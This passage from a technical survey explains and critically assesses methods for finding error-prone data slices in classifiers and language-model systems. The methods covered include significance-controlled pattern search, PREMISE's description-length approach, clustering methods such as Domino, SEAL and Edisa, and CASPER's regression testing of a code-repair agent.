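where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes beforehand. The e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg works even if the tests depend on one another in arbitrary ways. It brought the false discovery rates down to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

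The refund rule shows how much this conversion reduces power. With κ = 0.5, its p-value of 0.00004 from Fisher's test becomes an e-value of about 75. To be the only rule reported out of 500 at a 5% false discovery rate, it would need an e-value of at least 10,000 (500 / 0.05). But e-values from separate batches of new data can be multiplied. If a second test set gave the same result, the combined e-value would be about 5,700, and a third would bring it to about 430,000, far above the threshold.

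This version of the procedure needs a maximum number of patterns fixed in advance, and setting it too high makes every test stricter. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, adjusts to the number of patterns the search tried, but it restricts what the search can learn from the tests. In its basic form, the model choosing the next pattern receives only a rough category for each earlier e-value, not the outputs used to calculate it. The model also cannot return to a pattern that has had three rounds of testing or a very strong result. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same 10% limit, although its guarantee holds only with a probability of about 97%.

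Fresh data is easy to get in these experiments because a program can query a generator again and score the output automatically. Getting fresh data for a classifier of customer reviews takes more work because people have to label each new batch.

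## Choosing a small set of rules that do not repeat one another

A holdout check can confirm that a slice is error-prone, but it can't show that the slice is a different problem from the others on the list. Suppose a search over the 10,000 reviews returns these three rules (the last two are invented):

| Rule | Reviews | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains "refund" | 600 | 90 | 15% |
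| contains "a refund" | 480 | 73 | 15.2% |
| contains "for a refund" | 400 | 62 | 15.5% |

The error column adds up to 225, although the classifier made only 90 mistakes on these reviews. The column counts some mistakes more than once because every review with "for a refund" also satisfies the other two rules. New data would probably confirm all three rules for the same reason. A developer who sees ten such rules may plan a separate repair for each, even though they all describe the same failure.

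### Why the top of a ranked list repeats itself

If a rule scores high, a slightly changed version covers most of the same examples and usually scores high too. Proença and colleagues point out that the top-ranked rules therefore tend to describe the same region of the data in slightly different ways. Reporting every significant pattern makes the problem worse. Walter, Fischer and Vreeken (2023) note in *Finding Interpretable Class-Specific Patterns through Efficient Neural Search* that programs that do this often return tens of thousands of redundant patterns, even on small datasets.

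Longer rules can also seem to provide more evidence than they do. *Measurement Under Selection* cautions against treating a three-condition rule returned by a search as separate evidence that each condition explains an error.

Chen and colleagues tested whether overlapping slices share a cause by retraining an image classifier on data for one error-prone slice. Accuracy rose on that slice and on other slices that shared some of its tags. It fell slightly on slices that shared none, probably because the model overfitted the new data. They concluded that slices with different descriptions are not distinct bugs. They repaired only one slice, so it is unclear how often repairing one slice also improves others.

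However, merging slices can hide separate problems. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a slice-discovery method for images, favours several small, uniform slices over one broad one. For example, a model that does badly on blond men may have one problem with young men and another with men who have rosy cheeks, and a single slice for all blond men would not distinguish them. A good set therefore leaves out only rules that cover the same mistakes as other rules.

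### Scoring a set instead of single rules

Here is another invented search over the reviews. Excess errors are those beyond the number expected at the 10% baseline.

| Rule | Reviews | Errors | Excess errors | Excess errors outside the refund reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains "refund" | 600 | 90 | 30 | – |
| contains "money back" | 500 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| contains "voucher" | 500 | 70 | 20 | 20 |

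A ranking of single rules puts "refund" and "money back" at the top. But 450 of the "money back" reviews also contain "refund", and the other 50 have five errors, which is the baseline rate. Adding "money back" to "refund" therefore leaves the total at 30 excess errors. Adding "voucher" instead raises it to 50 because the two rules don't overlap, even though "voucher" has the lowest score of the three.

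A search can avoid repetition by building an ordered list, in which each rule applies only to examples that no earlier rule has covered. SSD++, a program by Proença and colleagues, builds such lists by repeatedly looking for the best rule for the remaining examples and adding it. In tests on 54 datasets, it did better than earlier methods on the quality and length of its lists and on how well they held up on new data.

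The rules in an ordered list are easy to misread out of context. SSD++ described 101 animals with five rules, and the last, "no feathers", covered 41 animals, all of them mammals. On its own, that rule covers 81 animals, only about half of them mammals. In the list it picks out only mammals because earlier rules have already removed the fish, insects and reptiles. A developer who copied a late rule from a list of errors and applied it by itself to next month's reviews would get a different slice.

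A pattern set has no order, so a reader can take each rule by itself, and rules may overlap. PREMISE looks for such a set. (A *pattern* here is a combination of words, much like the conditions of a rule.)

### Description length

PREMISE uses the *minimum description length* principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data, counting the length of the explanation itself.

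Suppose two people both know which documents a classifier got wrong. One must tell the other which documents contain each word, using as few bits as possible, where a bit is the answer to one yes/no question. If a word tends to occur in the misclassified documents, the sender can use their shared knowledge of the errors to shorten the message.

Suppose there are 100 documents, 20 of them errors, and a word occurs in 12. Without the labels, the sender has to pick out one of all the possible sets of 12 documents, which takes

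log₂ C(100, 12) ≈ 49.9 bits,

where C(100, 12) is the number of ways to choose 12 documents from 100. Now suppose that 10 of the 12 are errors. With the labels, the sender can pick 10 of the 20 errors and 2 of the 80 correct predictions separately, which takes

log₂ C(20, 10) + log₂ C(80, 2) ≈ 17.5 + 11.6 = 29.1 bits.

| Errors among the 12 documents | Without error labels | With error labels | Saving |
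|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.9 bits | 29.1 bits | 20.8 bits |
| 2 | 49.9 bits | 48.2 bits | 1.7 bits |

Two errors in 12 is close to the 20% baseline, so the labels hardly help.

The sender must also explain which words get this special treatment, and this is the *model cost*. Naming one word from a vocabulary of 2,000 takes log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. A saving of 20.8 bits pays for that, but a saving of 1.7 bits doesn't, so only the word with 10 errors becomes a pattern. (This is a simplified version of the calculation. PREMISE also has to describe how each pattern is built, so complicated patterns cost more.)

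The saving is closely related to a significance test. If someone shuffled the error labels, the chance of exactly 10 errors among the 12 documents would be about 1 in 1.8 million, or 1 in 2^20.8, which corresponds to 20.8 bits. Fisher's exact test adds up probabilities of this kind.

The bits needed to describe the model correct for the number of words the search could have tried. Doubling the vocabulary adds one bit to each word's name, so a word needs a split that is half as likely to arise by chance. Proença and colleagues proved a similar result for their ordered lists of rules, showing that the gain from adding a rule is equivalent to a Bayesian test of that rule plus a penalty for multiple testing.

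For the refund rule, with 90 errors in 600 reviews, the saving is about 15.8 bits. That is more than enough to name a word from a vocabulary of 2,000, and slightly more than the 14.3 bits needed for a vocabulary of 20,000. This test is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction, under which the rule narrowly failed Fisher's test as one of 2,940 tokens. At the 5% level, Bonferroni requires an extra factor of 20, or roughly 4.3 bits.

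The description is also longer when patterns repeat one another. Suppose "how" and "many" occur in the same 12 documents, 10 of which are errors. Locating the words as two patterns takes 2 × 29.1 = 58.2 bits. Combining them into one pattern, "how and many", reduces this to 29.1 bits, because the sender gives the locations only once. Both versions name two words, so the single pattern is about 29 bits shorter overall.

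### Adding and merging patterns

PREMISE can't compare every possible set of patterns, because a vocabulary of V words has 2^V word combinations and therefore 2^(2^V) sets of combinations. Instead, it searches greedily. It starts with no patterns, and at each step it adds a pattern or merges existing ones, choosing the change that shortens the total description most. It stops when no change shortens the description further. Candidates must also pass Fisher's exact test with a p-value below 0.01.

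A greedy search may not find the shortest description. Suppose a classifier has two separate problems, each causing 40 errors, and the word "late" occurs in 30 of the errors from each. The search may add "late" first because it covers 60 errors. It may then add a pattern for each problem to cover the remaining errors, ending with three patterns where two would have been enough.

### Either-or word groups

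Two words can also mark the same failure even if they never occur in the same document. For example, someone who asks about the "color" of a bench has no reason to also write "colour". PREMISE can group such words and combine the group with other words in a pattern, such as "what" together with one of "color", "colors" or "colour".

Grouping spellings can reveal a pattern when the evidence for each one alone is too weak. Suppose three spellings each occur in four of the 100 documents, and the classifier gets three of those four wrong. Each spelling alone has a p-value of about 0.025 and fails PREMISE's filter. The group occurs in 12 documents, nine of them misclassified, and has a p-value of about 0.00001.

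PREMISE finds candidates for a group by looking at a word's neighbours in a word embedding. The embedding is independent of the classifier, so the classifier's confusions don't shape the groups. But the choice of embedding determines which groups the search can find. An embedding trained on news articles may have no entry for "refnd", and words with opposite meanings are often neighbours because people use them in similar sentences.

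A group can also combine words that belong to different problems. One pattern from a system that answers questions about pictures combined "what" and "does" with any one of "say", "like", "think", "know" or "want". "What does the sign say" requires reading, while a question about what a person wants requires guessing their state of mind. A developer would have to check the questions for each verb to see whether the system fails at both.

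### What PREMISE found in 2022

In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) summarise the first experiments, which compared PREMISE with more than ten other methods on synthetic data. The researchers had planted patterns in the data, so they knew the right answer. Some methods, including Slice Finder, were too slow to finish. The other seven did poorly, often returning thousands of patterns when there were only a few to find. PREMISE gave a compact description even when the data was noisy and the numbers of errors and correct predictions were very unequal.

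The researchers then ran PREMISE on two systems that answer questions about pictures, Visual7W from 2016 and LXMERT from 2019. Both were among the best of their time. These are some of the error patterns for Visual7W:

| Pattern | Example question | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| how, many | how many elephants are there | counting |
| what, and one of color, colors, colour | what color is the bench | colours |
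| on, top, of | what is on the top of the cake | position |
| left, to | what can be seen to the left | position |
| what, does, and one of say, like, think, know, want | what does the sign say | reading, among others |

The counting pattern is the most convincing, because other researchers had already identified the problem by hand. LXMERT had some of the same patterns but not the one for colours. Hedderich and colleagues suggest that newer systems may be better at colours. The missing pattern is only weak evidence of this, because a system that makes fewer mistakes also leaves fewer errors in which the search can find patterns.

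The third experiment used a named-entity tagger, a program that marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Its F1 score was 0.93 on text like its training data but fell to 0.61 on new text. PREMISE described the tagger's errors with 190 patterns, while Anchors, which looks for a rule to explain each individual prediction, returned 4,100. The 190 patterns are much easier to read, but the smaller number isn't evidence that they are more accurate. The comparison also put Anchors at a disadvantage, because it isn't designed to keep the total small.

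To test whether the patterns were useful, the researchers trained the tagger further. Training on sentences that contained error patterns raised its F1 score to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen sentences, so the patterns helped select more useful training sentences. However, the pattern-guided training recovered only about a fifth of the original drop of 0.32.

The comparison doesn't show that the set of rules had to be compact. Sentences that match an error pattern are more likely to contain mistakes, so a repetitive list of error-prone rules might have selected equally useful sentences. Choosing the sentences the tagger was least certain about is another obvious alternative, and is harder to beat than random choice. The gain also doesn't show that the tagger got better at recognising names in general, because some of the patterns came from differences in how the two sets of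 texts were prepared and labelled.

### Later tests and the problem of false patterns

Two of PREMISE's developers, Jonas Fischer and Jilles Vreeken, later worked with Nils Philipp Walter to build DiffNaps, a neural network that learns patterns. They compared it with PREMISE and other methods in a harder test, using new synthetic datasets with 100 to 100,000 features and planted patterns of 5 to 15 features each.

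PREMISE had a soft F1 score of about 0.5, whatever the number of features. Soft F1 gives partial credit for incomplete patterns. PREMISE didn't finish within 24 hours on datasets with more than 20,000 features. DiffNaps did much better and handled all the datasets.

Walter and colleagues also removed features from the planted patterns at random, which is roughly what happens in text when a writer leaves out a word or uses a different one. If each feature has a 10% chance of being removed, a five-feature pattern stays complete 59% of the time, and a 15-feature pattern only 21% of the time. PREMISE was the best of the older methods in this test, but its score fell quickly even when few features were removed. DiffNaps was almost unaffected when up to 20% were removed.

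These results may understate how well PREMISE does on text, because error patterns such as "how many" are much shorter than the planted ones. On a table of diseases and symptoms with 131 features, PREMISE found 187 patterns and DiffNaps found 838. PREMISE's smaller set did as well on a measure that combines how much of the data the patterns cover with how specific they are to one class. DiffNaps also can't form either-or groups.

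PREMISE also doesn't guarantee any particular false discovery rate. Of 2,000 words that each occur in 600 of the 10,000 reviews and have no connection to the errors, about 20 would pass its filter by chance. The requirement that a rule save more than the 11 bits it adds to the model's description is stricter, but in the simplified calculation about four of the words would still meet it. It is therefore worth checking the rules on held-out data.

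*Discovering Significant Patterns under Sequential False Discovery Control* (Dalleiger and Vreeken, 2022) presents Spass, which looks for patterns that are significantly more or less common than expected and controls false discoveries as it searches. Spass updates the expected frequencies after each discovery, so a near copy of a pattern it has already found no longer stands out, and the same procedure limits both chance findings and repetition.

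### Comparing the outputs of language models

PREMISE can compare any two groups of texts, not only a classifier's errors and its correct predictions. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find how language model outputs change when someone edits the prompt or switches to another model. The paper's approach, Spotlight, collects typically 500 outputs from each version and searches for words that are more common in one version's outputs. It uses only patterns joined by "and", without the either-or groups. A person then reads the matching texts to work out what has changed.

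To choose a search method, the researchers made three tests with known differences. In the first, they changed the pronouns in stories about doctors so that half the doctors in one group were men, compared with 60% to 90% in the other. With 100 stories in each group, PREMISE found the difference at 70% and above but missed it at 60%. A significance filter makes such a miss likely, because the p-value is only about 0.1 when a male pronoun occurs in 60 of 100 stories in one group and 50 of 100 in the other. Each group would need nearly 300 stories for the same gap to give a p-value below 0.01.

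A simple word-counting method, c-tf-idf, found the pronouns at every level. But the test counted any gendered pronoun in the results as a success and did not penalize false patterns, so a method that always listed common words could pass. In the second test, the first four differences c-tf-idf reported were the common words "to", "you", "and" and "your".

The second test used emails from students to professors, with some formal phrases replaced by casual ones. When only exact matches counted, PREMISE had an F1 score of 0.37, and every other method that could run the test scored zero. Exact matching is harsh because it gives no credit for a pattern like "hope, email, finds, well", which PREMISE found for "I hope this email finds you well" and which is enough for a reader to recognise the phrase. When any overlap counted as a match, 90% of PREMISE's patterns were right, and it found 70% of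 the planted patterns.

In the third test, Hedderich and colleagues replaced positive adjectives in film reviews with negative ones. PREMISE found the common replacements but missed many of the rarer ones. Another program, PySubgroup, was better at finding replacements of medium frequency. The researchers chose PREMISE for the rest of their work because it could find longer patterns and rarely reported false ones.

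They also asked language models to find the differences directly. GPT-4o identified the pronouns in small samples, but 50 full stories per group exceeded the service's limit on text submitted per minute. Because the limit came from the service, this failure is poor evidence about how current models would do.

### Changes that nobody had asked for

Hedderich and colleagues asked two versions of Meta's Llama model for 500 short stories about a doctor's day. Adding a surname to the prompt produced patterns such as "He, he", and switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 produced "She, she". Counting the doctors confirmed that their gender had shifted:

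| Doctor in the prompt | Women, Llama 2 | Women, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| no name | 73% | 86% |
| Dr. Smith | 0.2% | 31% |
| Dr. Li | 44% | 79% |

(The paper's main text gives 56% for the share of women among Llama 2's Dr. Lis, but its own counts show that this is the share of men.)

An upgrade from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini had stranger effects. The words "oatmeal" and "breakfast" appeared together in 61% of the newer model's stories about Dr. Li and in none of the older model's. Among stories about a Kenyan farmer, the number containing the name Juma rose from 16 out of 500 to 310 out of 500.

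Patterns can also reveal rare failures. The researchers asked Llama 2 to judge a statement about gender from the viewpoint of an "agreeable" person. In 8% of its answers, it told the reader what the reader believed, which the pattern "You, you, believe" revealed. Someone who read ten of the answers would have a 43% chance of missing this.

When the prompt named Dr. Smith, PREMISE still described one change twice, reporting "He, he" as more common and "She, she" as less common. The pronouns mostly occur in different stories, so merging them with "and" wouldn't shorten the description. An either-or group might not help either, because the increase in one pronoun would partly cancel out the decrease in the other.

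### The user study

Hedderich and colleagues then tested whether the patterns help people notice such changes. They recruited 50 people online and excluded three who failed quality checks. Each of the remaining 47 compared two pairs of text groups, with ten texts of about 30 words in each group. The groups in one pair differed in the gender of the doctors, and those in the other differed in the crops on a farm ("corn" in one group, "maize" and "beans" in the other). Each participant saw a helpful word pattern for one pair and no pattern for the other.

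Without a pattern, fewer than 60% of the participants noticed the gender difference and only 25% noticed the crops. With a pattern, significantly more people found each difference, and the median time fell from 187 to 150 seconds for the doctors and from 190 to 154 seconds for the farms. Participants also found the task easier with a pattern, but their perceived effort and their confidence in their answers did not change significantly.

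The patterns did less to stop people from seeing differences that weren't there. The crops were, by design, the only systematic difference between the farm texts, but 54% of people without a pattern and 43% of people with one reported others, such as the size of the farm or the use of machinery. People with a pattern had some reason to keep looking, because nobody had told them that it covered every difference.

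The study was an easy test for the patterns, because each participant saw only one at a time and that pattern always pointed to the real difference. The pattern "maize, beans", for example, is nearly the answer itself. A developer using PREMISE may face 190 patterns, some of them false, and has to decide which ones matter. Most of the participants had also never programmed or tried to improve a prompt, so the results may not apply to engineers who look for errors as part of their job.

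## Finding slices by clustering instead of by rules

Clustering methods can look for failures that aren't tied to particular words, such as mistaking sarcastic complaints for praise. They turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then look for groups of nearby texts that the classifier often gets wrong, and a person or a program describes each group in words.

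The clusters depend heavily on the embedding. Using the classifier's own embeddings avoids the need for a second model, but a classifier that mislabels sarcastic reviews as positive may also place them close to sincere praise. A separate model's embeddings might keep the two groups apart.

### Domino's mixture model

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use a *mixture model*, which assumes that every example came from one of a fixed number of slices. Each slice has a centre and a spread among the vectors. It also has its own frequencies of true labels and of predictions. For each example, the program gives every slice a weight:

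weight = slice's share of the data × fit of the vector × (frequency of the true label in the slice)^γ × (frequency of the prediction in the slice)^γ.

Dividing a slice's weight by the total weight of all slices gives the probability that the example belongs to that slice. The analyst chooses γ, which sets how much the label and the prediction count compared with the meaning of the text.

Take a sarcastic complaint that the classifier called favourable, and suppose its vector fits two invented slices equally well:

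| | Sincere praise | Sarcastic complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all reviews | 30% | 3% |
| Truly unfavourable | 5% | 90% |
| Called favourable by the classifier | 95% | 80% |
| Weight at γ = 0 (leaving out the equal fit) | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Weight at γ = 1 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

The review's chance of belonging with the sarcastic complaints is 9% at γ = 0, 60% at γ = 1 and 96% at γ = 2. If γ is very large, the reviews' meaning hardly matters, and the slice becomes "unfavourable reviews classified as favourable", whatever they are about.

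The program infers the slices from the data using expectation-maximisation. It starts with a rough guess at the slices, calculates which examples belong to each, recalculates each slice from its members, and repeats. This procedure aims to find the slices that make the observed vectors, labels and predictions most probable.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the vectors of the slice's examples and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, leaving what is unusual about the slice. It then returns whichever of thousands of candidate phrases have vectors closest to the result. For pictures, this requires a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same vector space.

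### What planted slices can test

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino by planting slices in 1,235 settings: 984 with natural images, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. None used text. They planted the slices in three ways:

| Type | What the researchers did | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | made a subclass only 1–10% of its class in the data | 202 |
| Correlation | made a class tend to occur with some other property | 706 |
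| Noisy labels | gave 1–30% of a subclass the wrong label | 327 |

They then trained a classifier on the altered data and kept the setting only if the classifier's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice. Domino recovered 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, the closest phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

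Eyuboglu and colleagues also found that the choice of embedding mattered. They measured the share of a cluster's ten most typical members that belonged to the planted slice. For trained classifiers on natural images, this share was nearly 15 points higher with vectors from CLIP or another separately trained model than with the classifier's own. The difference was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a property also represents it internally.

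The 36% is weak evidence about how often Domino would find a natural failure. The researchers built the planted slices from existing labels, so the slices all had names, and they all had large error gaps. The refund reviews, with a gap of about five points, would not have qualified as a planted slice. A natural failure may be smaller, have no obvious name or overlap with several others. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* objects that this kind of test overlooks any failure that the existing labels don't record.

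Some planted slices were also easy to find for reasons that have little to do with clustering. For example, classifiers trained to detect collapsed lungs can learn to rely on chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. The collapsed lungs such a classifier misses are mostly in patients without drains, so a list of them is already close to the right slice. In the natural-image settings with correlation slices, a baseline that ignored the images and sorted examples only by true label and prediction did better than Domino. Correlation settings made up 57% of the whole test.

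The scoring is lenient too. It compares each planted slice with the cluster that matches it best, so a method isn't penalized for also returning several meaningless clusters. A developer who doesn't know the slices in advance has to work out which clusters are meaningful.

The test may be too harsh because a classifier trained on altered data can have other, unplanned failures, and a method that found one of those would get no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues dealt with this by adding simulated classifiers whose other errors were random. That makes the score easier to interpret, but the errors of real classifiers rarely follow such a simple pattern.

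### Typical members and the rest of the cluster

Domino's clusters look better if you look only at their most typical members. *CB-SLICE* retested Domino on four image datasets with known error groups, using three classifiers for each. Between 41% and 86% of a cluster's ten most typical members belonged to the right group, compared with between 2% and 58% of the whole cluster. With an ordinary classifier on a dataset of bird photographs, the figures were 53% and 5%, respectively.

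A developer who names a cluster after reading ten examples may therefore be describing only a small part of it. Chen and colleagues cite three studies that found that clusters from such methods often lacked a common theme.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* proposes a measure of a slice's coherence that doesn't require knowing the true slices. It links each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding, counts the links between members of the slice, and divides by the number of members. The paper's method, MCSD, looks for a slice with both a high loss and many such links. On images with planted slices, 47–61% of the ten most typical members of MCSD's slices belonged to the planted slice, compared with 36–53% for Domino. However, the measure depends on the embedding, so a slice can score well because its members share a topic unrelated to the errors.

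### SEAL and the naming of groups

*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) brought clustering to text classifiers. It takes roughly the 2% of test examples with the highest loss and represents each by the numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer. It then groups them with k-means++, which assigns each example to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. The number of centres is about √(n/2) for *n* examples, so 800 reviews would give 20 groups. Finally, SEAL passes the members of each group to the language model GPT-3, which generates a short name for the group.

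For groups of more than 25 texts, the names often became as vague as "restaurant reviews", so Rajani and colleagues split large groups until each had fewer than 25 members. They discarded the names that were still generic and measured the classifier's accuracy on every test review that matched one of the others. These are some of the results:

| Classifier and reviews | Group name | Matching reviews | Accuracy | Overall accuracy |
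|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, Yelp | Club reviews | 574 | 90% | 95% |
| ALBERT, Yelp | Waterfront business reviews | 11 | 72% | 95% |
| DistilBERT, Amazon | SD card reviews | 13 | 61% | 89% |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | Reviews of foreign films | 262 | 80% | 86% |

Measuring accuracy on all matching reviews was sensible, because a group made up of high-loss examples will always have low accuracy. But the matching reviews include the errors that suggested the name. The classifier got about three of the 11 waterfront reviews wrong, and if those three led GPT-3 to the name, the low accuracy follows automatically. The club reviews are harder to explain this way, because they contain about 57 errors compared with an expected 29. Testing the classifier on new reviews would settle whether it is less accurate on either group.

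The names also don't fit every member of their clusters. A sample from "Dentist reviews" includes a patient who saw an ear, nose and throat doctor about a migraine. One from "Chain restaurant reviews" describes a doughnut shop that the customer chose because it "wasn't a chain".

The reviews in that group may have something else in common, which a name such as "chain restaurant reviews" would hide. In another of them, the writer expected a Mexican restaurant to be "okay, nothing great" and was pleasantly surprised. Both reviews were favourable, but the classifier labelled them unfavourable. In a worked scenario from Rajani and colleagues, a user explores the clusters by hand and finds many reviews in which an experience turned out better than the customer had expected. No single word marks that kind of review, so clustering could reveal this failure even though word rules would probably miss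 it.

SEAL prompts GPT-3 for a label based on the most relevant "topics or concepts", which makes topical names likely. The prompt contains only members of the group, so GPT-3 had no information about whether the reviews that the classifier got right were also about chain restaurants. Current language models can process many more examples at once and would probably write better names, but the prompt would still need to include reviews from outside the group for comparison.

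Some clusters came from annotation mistakes. Groups with names such as "terrible food" contained reviews labelled as favourable, and in many of these groups the classifier had been right. Finding such mistakes is useful, but the remedy is to correct the test set, not the classifier.

### Edisa and the DEIM benchmark

Hua and colleagues adapted Domino's mixture model to text. Domino treats the true label and the prediction as categories, so it can't distinguish a narrow mistake from a confident one. Their method, Edisa, can distinguish them because it uses the numerical difference between the true label and the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier gives an unfavourable review an 80% chance of being favourable, the difference is 0.8 for each category, compared with 0.55 if it gives a 55% chance.

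Their benchmark, DEIM, has nine datasets. Six come from standard collections. Two of these cover sentiment, and the other four cover grammar, whether two questions match, whether a sentence answers a question, and whether one sentence follows from another. The remaining three datasets contain online comments that mention gender, race or religion, labeled for toxicity. Hua and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which date from 2018 to 2020, on each dataset.

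The first part of the benchmark, *Discover*, asks whether slices found in one set of texts predict errors in another. Edisa learns its slices from labelled validation data and then flags the test texts that fall into error-prone ones. It doesn't know the test labels, so it adds up the possibilities for every label a text might have. The table shows the share of flagged texts that the classifier really got wrong, averaged over the nine datasets:

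| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Least confident predictions | Random texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| ELECTRA | 51% | 38% | 47% | 18% |

On average, Domino did no better than picking the texts the classifier was least confident about. It may trail Edisa partly because it flags more texts, since precision usually falls as a method moves on to less certain cases. On the question-matching data with ELECTRA, Domino flagged 3,159 texts and Edisa flagged 152.

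The comparison between Edisa and the confidence baseline is fairer because both flagged the same number of texts, but some of the differences are small. On the grammar data with BERT, Edisa flagged 38 of 1,043 sentences, and the classifier had misclassified 24 of them, compared with 21 of the baseline's 38. If the classifier's error rate was about 22%, as the random sample suggests, Edisa found only about a tenth of the errors.

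An experiment that removed parts of Edisa suggests that meaning contributed little on the dataset about whether a sentence answers a question. When Edisa used only the classifier's probabilities, 58% of the texts it flagged were misclassified. Adding the embedding raised this to 60%. Edisa was also sensitive to its settings. With a heavier weight on the embedding, it flagged only one sentence in the grammar data, and the classifier had labeled that sentence correctly.

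*Explain*, the second part, tests whether slices correspond to DEIM's linguistic features. In one test, Hua and colleagues mixed misclassified texts that shared a feature, such as negation, with an equal number of random texts, then checked how many of the texts chosen for the feature ended up in error-prone slices. Edisa had an average F1 score of 29% and Domino 28%. The average precision of 19% is puzzling because at least half the texts in the mixture, as described, have the feature, so selecting texts at random should give a precision of about 50%. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well either method finds features.

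In the other test, on the real datasets, Hua and colleagues looked for features significantly more common inside a slice and measured what share of the slice was misclassified texts with that feature. For Edisa, the average ranged from about 2% on one set of film-review sentences to 41% on the comments about religion, so a feature can be significantly associated with a slice and still describe very few of its errors. Edisa beat Domino on six of the nine datasets by a score that also counts how many of a feature's errors end up in the same slice.

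The third part, *Improve*, uses the flagged texts to raise accuracy. The simplest repair is to reverse the classifier's answer for each one. With two categories, this helps only if more than half of the flagged answers were wrong. On the question-answering data, BERT had misclassified 188 of the 313 texts Edisa flagged. Reversing all the flagged answers corrected those mistakes and introduced 125 new ones, a net gain of 63 correct answers in 5,463 texts, or just over one percentage point.

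| Average change in accuracy | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the flagged answers | +2.8 points | +2.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Leaving out the flagged texts | +4.0 points | +4.2 points | +1.2 points |

(The second row gives the change in accuracy on the remaining texts.)

Hua and colleagues also used Edisa to choose further training examples for BERT on the question-answering data. With 3,000 to 10,000 examples, this classifier was significantly more accurate than one trained on the examples with the least confident predictions. By 16,000 examples, the two were about equally accurate.

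These gains show that Edisa can predict errors, but not that it finds slices a person would recognise. A method could flag the right texts and improve accuracy even if the texts in each cluster had no common theme. Edisa also puts each text in only one slice, so a sarcastic review about a refund can't belong to both a sarcasm slice and a refund slice. And it doesn't work directly with GPT-type models, which many current classifiers use.

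### Asking an annotator

A person can supply some of the missing meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' active slice discovery, an annotator says whether a few errors belong to the same slice. A small model learns from these answers and selects the example it classifies with the least confidence. The annotator judges that example, and the process repeats.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a large collection of comments labelled for toxicity. They represented each comment either by the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B or by the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, which converts those activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any one comment. The best result for a slice called "disagree" was 85.8%, using 250 of 12,504 labels (2%, the low end of the procedure's 2–10% range).

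Slices about identities, such as "female" and "christian", needed only a few hundred labels. With one of the simpler models, some slices based on reactions, including "disagree" and "sad", hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments about women or Christians tend to share vocabulary, so a word list might have found many of them. The procedure therefore needs the most labels for some of the slices where a developer would most want an alternative to rules.

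The accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing how common each slice is. If 80% of comments were outside the "disagree" slice, a model that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate. The 85.8% is also the best result from several combinations, so it is somewhat inflated.

The slices in these experiments were already defined, and existing labels stood in for the annotator. The results therefore show how much effort it takes to find the other members of a known slice. They are weaker evidence about whether an annotator would recognise a new slice from a handful of errors.

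### Grouping test cases by behaviour

Clustering can group inputs by what a system does with them instead of by their meaning. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups test cases this way for a system built on a language model, and uses the groups for *regression testing*, which checks whether a change to the system has made anything worse.

Muse and colleagues use the example of a software repair agent, which reads a problem description, explores the code, and writes a fix that must pass a set of tests. They ran the agent on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and calculated ten signals from each record of its work. These include the share of steps it spent on testing, how often its tests failed, and whether it edited the same files as the accepted solution.

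An evolutionary search then divides the 500 problems into slices. It starts with random divisions, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this for thousands of rounds. A division is better when the problems in each slice have similar signals and mostly the same outcome, either success or failure. Most of the resulting slices held between 5 and 19 problems.

On average, 97–98% of the problems in a CASPER slice had the same outcome, compared with 74–84% for two standard clustering methods. This is partly because CASPER's search used the outcomes and the other methods didn't. Putting solved and unsolved problems in separate slices would give 100%. In two of the three comparisons, signals within CASPER's slices were more similar than those within either other method's slices. In the third, they were less similar than those of one method.

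When the agent changes, CASPER reruns one to four problems from each slice and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. The four changes that Muse and colleagues studied show why an overall score isn't enough:

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change of prompt | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second change of prompt | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
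| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |

Some slices got worse even when the agent improved greatly, but a slice counted as worse after a single extra failure, and the search had deliberately collected problems that the agent solved the first time. If an agent solves each of five such problems 90% of the time, there is a 41% chance that it will fail at least one on a second run, even if nothing has changed. Muse and colleagues set the language model's randomness to its minimum, which should reduce this effect, but small slices are still an unreliable measure.

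Across the four changes, CASPER's ranking scored 8–49% higher than a random order. With one rerun per slice, about a tenth of the full test, the gain was 8–34%. Reaching 49% took three reruns per slice, or 156 of the 500 problems. Random order is a weak baseline, and a simple ranking by the change in failures among the rerun problems would have been a more informative comparison.

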